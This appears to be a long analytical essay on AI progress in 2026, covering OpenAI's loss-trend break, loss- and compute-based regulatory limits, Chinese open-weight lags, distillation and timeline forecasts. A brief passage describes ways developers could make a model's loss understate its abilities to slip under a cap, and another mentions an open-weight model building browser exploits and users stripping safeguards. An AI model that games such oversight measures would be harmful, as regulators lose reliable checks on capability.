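Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham at METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

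Scaling laws predict that if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss will fall by less each year, because its reducible part shrinks by a constant percentage a year. With effective compute growing 15× a year, an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, a loss of 0.9 would fall by 0.11 in the first year, 0.10 in the second and 0.09 in the third.

The ratio is sevenfold largely because loss fell so slowly in the earlier period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, and at the earlier period's fitted rate of 0.022 a year, a fall of that size would take more than three and a half years. That one early step was therefore about as large as the entire fall the fitted line shows before the break.

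The table shows the yearly growth in effective compute that would produce each rate. It uses the two scaling exponents from earlier, 0.05 and 0.093, and two guesses at the irreducible loss. The first two columns of results start from a loss of 0.9, and the last covers a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over four years.

| Exponent | Irreducible loss | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 | Average, 2022–2026 |
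|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1.6× | 45× | 3.8× |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.5× | 1,800× | 12× |
| 0.093 | 0 | 1.3× | 8× | 2.0× |
| 0.093 | 0.4 | 1.6× | 56× | 3.8× |

These figures are rough, because the exponents come from ordinary text, and code may scale differently. But in every row, the earlier rate is far too slow for an industry whose effective compute was growing about 15× a year, while the four-year average doesn't require unusually fast progress. So we have to explain why OpenAI's base models barely improved for so long, as well as why they then improved so quickly.

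### Could the test text be misleading?

A change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may explain part of the flat stretch. GPT-4o used a new tokenizer, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures don't correct for it. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well will have about 5% more loss per token, because each token carries more information. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96, enough to hide two years of improvement at the earlier rate. This would make the break look sharper than it was, but it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

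The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a separate possibility, that recent models might have improved on OpenAI's test without improving as much on other text, because they train on more code. The best evidence against this comes from *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, in which Ivanov measured 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Models that predicted one kind of text well also tended to predict the others well, and Ivanov's main result barely changed with the kind used.

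That makes the choice of code a less likely explanation, but OpenAI's particular sample, which it acknowledges is small, could still distort the result. AI may also have written some of the sample, in which case models trained on AI-written code would predict it more easily. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and I agree, though I have little confidence in the exact ratio.

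### Testing the causes

Larger training runs probably explain a good part of the fall. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had roughly the same loss as GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. OpenAI could therefore train a much better base model a year before the break, but it then went back to weaker ones for its main products. If we drew the line only through models that set a new low in loss, some of the improvement would move from 2026 to early 2025.

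The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart is the date, so the chart doesn't show how much larger the 2026 runs were. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Scale would explain the fall if the new models lay on the curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, while points well below that curve would mean that better algorithms or data had helped. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but that doesn't establish whether scale explains the fall in OpenAI's loss.

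Better data could lower loss on code quickly, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still produce gains. But researchers outside the companies have seen only gradual improvement. In Patel and Han's small training runs, better public datasets and recipes together improved efficiency by less than 2× a year, which is too slow to cause a sudden break. To cause one, OpenAI would have had to find something much better than the public methods or introduce many improvements at once.

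AI-assisted research fits the timing of the break poorly. The forum user dprkay guesses that algorithmic progress takes three to six months to show up in pretraining, so the work behind a base model from early 2026 would date from autumn 2025 or before. METR thought factors other than AI still played a large part at Anthropic then. OpenAI's heaviest use of AI came later. In dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, daily token spending by researchers at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500.

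AI may have contributed more to the models that followed, and Pachocki expects its contribution to grow. OpenAI's essay suggests that a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This forecast is about later research, so it is not evidence that AI caused the break in February.

### A backlog released at once

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, which gw describes as common knowledge. On this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of research by its human staff, and used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger runs. The break came at about the same time as Spud, a base model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years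 of research coming to fruition at once.

gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for another large run, and perhaps for several that overlapped. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

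A two-year backlog would be large enough. If training compute could have grown 5× a year and software efficiency 3×, two unused years of both would amount to a 225× increase in effective compute. That would lower a loss of 0.9 to 0.78 under the least favourable assumptions in the table, and to about 0.70 or lower under the other three. OpenAI plausibly had much of that compute available, since its total computing power had grown far faster than the training compute of most leading models.

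GPT-4.5 is some evidence against this account, because OpenAI did scale up pretraining once during the supposed failure. The company may have found the model too expensive to build on, or its problem may have been something other than size. The account is also compatible with AI assistance, since agents could have helped implement the saved-up ideas.

The next few base models should help distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI has been working through a backlog, its loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, whereas AI-assisted research should keep it falling quickly as the assistants improve. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased internal model is clearly better than GPT-6.2. One more model doesn't settle the question, because spare chips could be enough for several steps up in scale.

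### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and it does not show the clear break seen in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less distinctly. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

The two companies used different test data, so their losses can't be compared directly, but the shapes of their loss curves can. If AI-assisted research had caused the break at OpenAI, we might expect a similar one at Anthropic, where METR thinks AI had become the main source of faster progress. A stall that only OpenAI suffered explains the difference more easily, so Anthropic's curve favours gw's account. However, Anthropic's progress also accelerated, though less, so the two companies could still share a cause.

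According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, METR could not publish Anthropic's own assessment of how much the company had gained from fundamental algorithmic breakthroughs as opposed to better training methods. That assessment might be useful evidence.

### Why capability scores did not break

Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break at the time corresponding to OpenAI's sudden improvement. If better base models make better finished models, the improvement should also appear in these scores.

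Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, which METR presents as less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example in a long chain of thought, and improving that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have drawn on lower loss and better use of output tokens in different proportions over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly.

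The explanation easily fits 2023 to 2025, when reasoning improved and loss stayed flat, but it is incomplete for 2026. If gains from lower loss and better reasoning add together, a much faster fall in loss should have raised the capability trend unless gains from reasoning slowed at about the same time. They may have slowed, since dprkay thinks reinforcement learning may already take so much of training compute that its share can't double again. Alternatively, the same fall in loss may now add less to benchmark scores. Until someone determines which happened, the break in the loss trend isn't good evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster.

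### Limits set by loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's record to support the proposal for "common limits" based partly on loss. Kahn reports that the essay was partly a response to Anthropic's announcement, two days earlier, of an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled had already alarmed many researchers.

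The main advantage of a loss limit over a compute limit is that it accounts for better algorithms and data. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers a loss limit much better because a large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from more efficient use of compute. But developers have to predict a run's loss from smaller runs, while they can calculate its compute in advance.

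How soon such a limit would matter depends heavily on which trend continues. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate and in about two years and nine months at the old one.

Kaplan supports shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but considers it an incomplete basis for a limit. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, as measured by indices such as the ECI, with almost no change in loss. A developer could therefore stay under a loss limit while its models became much more dangerous.

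Ivanov's measurements suggest how large this gap might be. They fit the equation

ECI = constant − b × log-perplexity + c × release date

where b is the effect of a better base model and c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. The 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026, and Ivanov adjusted their losses for differences in tokenizers. The estimate of c is 6.9 ECI points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. A cap on loss would therefore leave progress at 52% of its current pace, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

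Ivanov calls this the most a cap could achieve, and warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. Developers of open models can copy post-training methods and outputs from the leaders, which probably raises the open models' gains at a fixed loss. A cap would also change developers' behaviour. If they moved their chips and researchers to reinforcement learning, as Anthropic fears, progress under the cap could be faster than 52%. Lorica notes that reinforcement learning also has its own alignment problems.

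Developers might also find ways to make a model's loss understate its abilities. Ivanov's example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its average loss on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would catch something that crude, but subtler versions might be harder to detect.

Anthropic's remaining objection, in Lorica's account, is that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. If gw is right, something similar happened at OpenAI, where two years of unused research and spare chips produced a sudden fall in loss once the company could train large base models again. A limit on large training runs that allowed research to continue could build up the same kind of backlog, and progress would be fastest just after the developers lifted the limit.

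## What developers with less compute have achieved

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than the leading American ones, so the distance between their models is another test of how much compute matters. Suppose a leader has c times as much training compute as a follower, and both grow at the same rate. The follower then reaches each level of capability late, by

lag in years = ln c / ln g

where g is the yearly growth factor of effective compute. If compute alone determined capability, g would be 5, the yearly growth in training compute. If both developers also have the same software, improving 3× a year, g is 15 and the lag is shorter. At 10× a year, g is 50.

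Estimates of c depend on what one compares. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, puts US computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares single sites. It uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia could use, and from that how many chips it held. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), which makes the campus one of China's largest AI data centres, with about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

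| Leader's advantage in compute | Lag if only compute matters | With software progress of 3× a year | With software progress of 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7× (countries) | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 14× (largest sites) | 20 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 25× (chip makers) | 24 months | 14 months | 10 months |

### The measured lags

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. It compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight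 model appears.

With g at 15, we would expect Moonshot's 93-day lag from a developer with half the leader's training compute, or two thirds if only compute mattered. Moonshot is very unlikely to have even half. Amazon is further evidence against the compute view, since it can afford far more chips than Moonshot, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at reasoning models' average rate of 14 points a year. A short lag can therefore correspond to a large difference in capability when frontier models have just improved quickly. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier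 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Some of the variation probably comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on the nine with public questions, but 8–10 months on the eight with private ones. The newsletter Interconnects also suggests that Artificial Analysis's main index may represent the true frontier poorly. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot's model ranked second on that index at launch, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which it only matched on the index Raschka used.

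Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If the leaders typically hold a model for three months before release, a nine-month lag between public releases means the followers are actually a year behind, unless they hold their own models for just as long.

The private benchmarks seem to be the better guide. Their lags of 8–10 months match what the table gives for a sevenfold compute disadvantage when shared software improves 3× a year. The lags in cybersecurity are closer to the table's 10× column. All the measured lags are shorter than the 15 months that a sevenfold disadvantage would imply if only compute mattered. They therefore contradict the strict version of the compute view but are consistent with a version in which shared software matters too.

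### Which chips to count

A country's total compute is a poor measure of what one developer can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China would lag by only three to six months despite America's fivefold advantage in compute, because both countries split their chips among many companies. By its estimates, now somewhat dated, OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. A country that concentrated its chips in one project could make up much of the difference.

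Even a modest data centre can also complete a very large training run given enough time. If each H100-equivalent delivers 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples, Huawei's campus could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 48 days. A run the size of Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take eight months there, compared with 17 days at Colossus 2. A developer using Huawei's campus could produce one strong model but would have little compute left for experiments or customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that US export controls have more effect on a whole industry than on any single training run.

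Chinese companies also use many chips that counts of Huawei's production leave out. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rented capacity on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips from a company based in Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Huawei's campus. Smuggling adds more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, about nine times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives for the campus.

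Parekh (2026) writes that in November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and training on American models' outputs. This could become the best available test of how much Chinese developers depended on all three. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses foreign chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

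If that forecast is right, Moonshot would fall further behind even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. A model released 64 days behind is about eight months behind after half a year without a successor, and 14 months behind after a year. Other open-weight developers could fill the gap, but the American measures affect most of them too. The forecast is second-hand, and a company facing restrictions may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Still, it suggests that Moonshot regards compute as a limit on its pace.

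### Capability copied from larger models

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. A rival who only buys access to a closed model usually gets just the text, but the text is often enough for distillation to work.

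In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek measured the advantage of training on a stronger model's outputs. It tested two methods separately on a 32-billion-parameter base model made by Alibaba. After more than 10,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, it solved 72.6% without any reinforcement learning. R1 itself, which has about 20 times as many parameters, solved 79.8%.

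The student model learned from solutions it would rarely have found by itself. Its training took little compute only because DeepSeek had already trained R1. DeepSeek owned both models, but when a company distils a competitor's model, the company's compute total excludes the competitor's training run, so the company's software looks more efficient than it is.

Outsiders don't know how much of the Chinese models' capability comes from distilling American ones. Distillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a model trained on another's outputs seldom surpasses it by much, and K3.1 Pro outscored nearly every closed model on one index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes Moonshot's previous model to good work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments, done with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. One of that model's techniques, which changes how each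 layer uses the outputs of earlier layers, matched a standard design with 20% less training compute in Moonshot's experiments. That saving is equivalent to about two and a half months of software progress at a rate of 3× a year.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training affects both who can build a dangerous model and how good the best model is. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call these the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year, which also helps the largest spenders.

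A longer version of the paper, by Pilz and colleagues (2023), writes performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money invested in training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train today, software improves 3× a year, and compute per dollar improves 1.49× a year. The cost then falls by a factor of about 4.5 each year. A developer with a constant budget of $100 million can afford the capability after 18 months, and one with $10 million can afford it after about three years. If software improves 10× a year instead, these times shrink to 10 and 20 months. In either case, by the time the $100 million developer can afford the original capability, a developer still spending $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $10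 billion at the start.

In practice, leaders spend more every year, so their advantage grows. If the leader's budget grew 3.5× a year, in line with the cost of training runs, it would rise nearly sevenfold in those 18 months. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large spenders will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, though small specialised models can be exceptions, for example in biology.

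In the simple model, everyone can use the same efficiency improvements, and developers have only the models they train themselves. Capabilities would spread more slowly if leading developers kept their methods secret, and they spread much faster when weights are open, because a user then pays only to run the model. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, built working one-click attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

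A leading developer's better models can help defenders during the lag, for instance by finding and repairing flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but the time available is short. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's hardest simulated network by about the middle of 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields attack may be so much easier than defence that even a much better model cannot protect people once dangerous capabilities are widely available.

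### What happens to legal thresholds

The access effect gradually undermines laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must assess and reduce those risks. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

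A capability that once needed 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 after ln 10 / ln s years, where s is the yearly rate of software progress. This takes 2.1 years at 3× a year and one year at 10×. From then on, a developer could reach that capability without crossing either threshold. The compute needed would have fallen below California's threshold almost immediately.

The table applies this to Claude Mythos Preview, counting from April 2026 and using Greenblatt's guess of about 10^27 FLOP.

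| Software progress | Mythos-level model needs under 10^26 FLOP | Mythos-level model needs under 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | From May 2028 | From June 2030 |
| 10× a year | From April 2027 | From April 2028 |

The relevant rate here is catch-up progress, and some estimates of it are well above 10× a year. Scale dependence, however, implies slower progress for developers with less compute. At the fixed-compute rate of 1.9× a year, a tenfold fall in the compute required would take 3.6 years.

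Distillation can bring a model under a threshold without any wait. If a student needed, say, 5% of its teacher's training compute, the student of a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A law that counted only the compute used to train the student would not cover the student.

Compute thresholds work much better for capabilities that nobody has reached before. The performance effect keeps the largest spenders in front, and their training runs are far above both limits. Grok 4's training run, for example, used about five times California's limit and 50 times the EU's. Lowering the limits each year would also cover the followers, but would soon bring in developers with small budgets. At an assumed $2 an hour for an H100, 10^25 FLOP already costs only about $19 million. Alternatively, the AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model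 below the threshold as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users.

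## How the forecast date changes with the assumed driver

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 1,000 times as much effective compute as today's best model. The number is only illustrative, since nobody knows how far away any real threshold is, but it shows how much a forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks drives progress. If growth is steady, the time left is

years = ln 1,000 / (ln g₁ + ln g₂)

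where g₁ is the yearly growth factor of training compute and g₂ that of software efficiency. With compute growing 5× a year and software 3×, this is 6.9 / 2.7, or 2.6 years. The table shows what happens if compute slows to 2× a year, and if AI doubles software's log growth, which would raise it from 3× a year to 9×.

| Assumption about software | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute slows to 2× a year |
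|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| Log growth shrinks in proportion to compute's | 2.6 years | 5.9 years |
| AI doubles log growth, independent of compute | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| AI doubles log growth, which still shrinks with compute's | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |

Counting from December 2026, the forecast dates range from autumn 2028 to late 2032. While compute keeps growing at its old rate, the date is the same whether or not software progress depends on compute, so the historical record can't show whether it does. Once compute growth slows, that dependence changes the date by about two years.

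An error in the estimated distance to the threshold also shifts the forecast date more when growth is slow. If the capability really requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, the 2.6-year forecast lengthens by 10 months and the 5.9-year forecast by two years.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra used biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs, to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then projected when a developer could afford that much compute as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. She estimated a 10% chance of such an AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

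The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, or about 26–41% progress a year. Most later estimates are 3× a year or more. Suppose the target was a billion times the effective compute of 2020, and training compute grew 2× a year from then on. If better algorithms halved the requirement every two and a half years, developers would reach the target in 2041. If algorithms improved 3× a year, developers would reach it in 2032.

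Slow software progress was therefore enough to delay a forecast of this type by a decade. Cotra's biological comparisons added a separate uncertainty, because their estimates of the required compute differed by many factors of ten. Each factor of ten moves the slower forecast in the example by 2.4 years.

### A model in which compute drives everything

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker make software depend entirely on compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model starts from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and software improves according to

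growth of software = (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute

once the process has settled down. Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where s is the slope of log time horizon against log training compute. Halving the log growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon.

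The researchers checked whether s is constant using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share a recipe. A single slope fitted both families well over about four orders of magnitude of compute (R² = 0.91). R² rose to 0.95 when they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, which would make a slowdown worse if it continued. The test covers only the effect of training compute, so it provides no evidence that experiments alone limit software progress.

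For future compute, the researchers used OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. On these projections, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after the slowdown. If growth fell to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone originally forecast for the start of 2029 would be delayed by two years, and one forecast for the start of 2030 by four.

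This also means the delay could almost vanish if progress before 2028 is fast enough. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a working month of about 167 hours is about five doublings away. At the paper's rate of one doubling every seven months, models would reach it in late 2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the horizon now doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If it doubles every four months, models would reach a working month around August 2027, before the projected slowdown.

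The faster trend is also a problem for the model. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the exponential growth rate by 75%, so under the model, compute growth would have had to rise from 5× a year to about 17×. Training compute did not grow that fast. Training for reasoning is a more natural explanation, but the model doesn't account for new techniques that raise capability without a matching rise in compute.

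An appendix to the paper adds researchers as an input. If compute has a weight of 0.45 in research and labour 0.55, as in Greenblatt's best guess, and labour keeps growing 2.5× a year, then slowing compute growth to 2× a year would delay the threshold in the worked example to 4.9 years. This is about midway between the results for independent and fully dependent software. The threshold would come sooner if AI made research labour grow faster.

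### When compute might slow

Epoch AI argues that growth in compute is likely to slow because larger expansions take longer to build. A developer can rent a few hundred chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for a much larger one, so longer construction times also delay the expansions that follow. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

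At the time of that estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer waits, it would take until about 2035, which means the dollar value of compute would grow 1.5× a year. If compute per dollar also improves 1.49× a year, computing power grows about 2.3× a year, close to the slow case in the worked example.

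The slowdown isn't visible yet. OpenAI roughly tripled its compute budget for 2026, and Anthropic's spending has been growing about 4× a year. Construction can also go much faster than usual, as when xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI thought training compute could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two even if a developer's total compute grew more slowly, because developers could use a larger share of their chips for training. Lead times therefore matter much more to a forecast for the 2030s than to one for 2028.

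### Explosions and fizzles

A forecast that doesn't rely on new chips needs an estimate of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens after AI can do all AI research. A developer could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, which would speed up progress at once. Progress after that depends on whether better software supplies new research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

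The table applies the simple model to a thousandfold gain in software efficiency, or about ten doublings. It assumes a fixed stock of chips and a first doubling that takes two months, almost four times as fast as when efficiency grows 3× a year.

| r | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months |
| 1.2 | 13 months |
| 1 | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 4 years |
| 0.6 | 29 years |

Eth and Davidson conclude that r is probably above 1, and that the first fully automated system could lead to dramatically better AI within months. But they measure research effort by the number of human researchers. Experimental compute has also grown quickly, and leaving it out makes their estimate of r too high. Scale dependence could lower r further. In the table, reducing r from 1.2 to 0.6 lengthens the time from 13 months to 29 years.

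In practice, the thousandfold increase would not take 29 years, because training compute would supply all of it within ten even if it grew just 2× a year. When r is well below 1, the date depends mostly on hardware, and forecasts based on compute become relevant again. When r is above 1, the date depends mostly on how soon AI can take over the research.

### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project forecasts when that handover will happen, and its dates have moved a long way in both directions. Its scenario *AI 2027* described a rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In December 2025, the group published a new model that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the group assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less.

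Early results seemed to support the later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Without counting any help from AI, they expected it to take longer than that, because they thought growth in training compute and human labour would slow.

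By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the estimated doubling time for METR's time horizon had fallen from five and a half months to four. He had also cut the horizon that coding automation would require, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one. That cut removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. A change in the doubling time affects every remaining doubling, so it has a larger effect when the target is far away.

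The time horizon is an unreliable basis for such a forecast because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to full automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore began using the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, so that zero means AI gives no help, and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals. A threefold speed-up would become fivefold after one interval and ninefold after two. The speed-up measures automation more directly than the time horizon does, but much of the evidence for it comes from engineers' own estimates.

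In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI. METR then found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

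| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in Anthropic employees' reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7× speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

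The first four methods mostly extend a faster recent trend and don't depend on automation accelerating progress further. So a forecaster can expect a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2028 without believing in an intelligence explosion.

The agreement between the forecast dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the evidence behind them comes from one company, Anthropic. If METR is wrong about Anthropic, several of the dates shift together. In the worked example, the threshold is 15 months away if the overall pace is twice the old one, and two years away if it is 1.3 times the old one, which would not have surprised METR.

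The February 2027 date needs the most caution. Lifland and colleagues ran their model with many combinations of assumptions and kept the runs that matched the 1.7× speed-up from AI they had inferred from METR's figures. Their August forecasts had given such a speed-up very little probability, so the runs they kept are unusual, and if METR's figures are far off, they kept the wrong runs. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2× speed-up in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

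### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, gives a condition for acceleration to continue instead of a date. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They break the feedback loop into three effects:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

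If the product is below 1, progress driven by the loop gradually dies out. At exactly 1, progress grows exponentially, and above 1 its growth rate keeps rising.

They assume that software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which puts the returns to research at ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a 1% gain in software efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1%, so a full point must increase it by about 15%.

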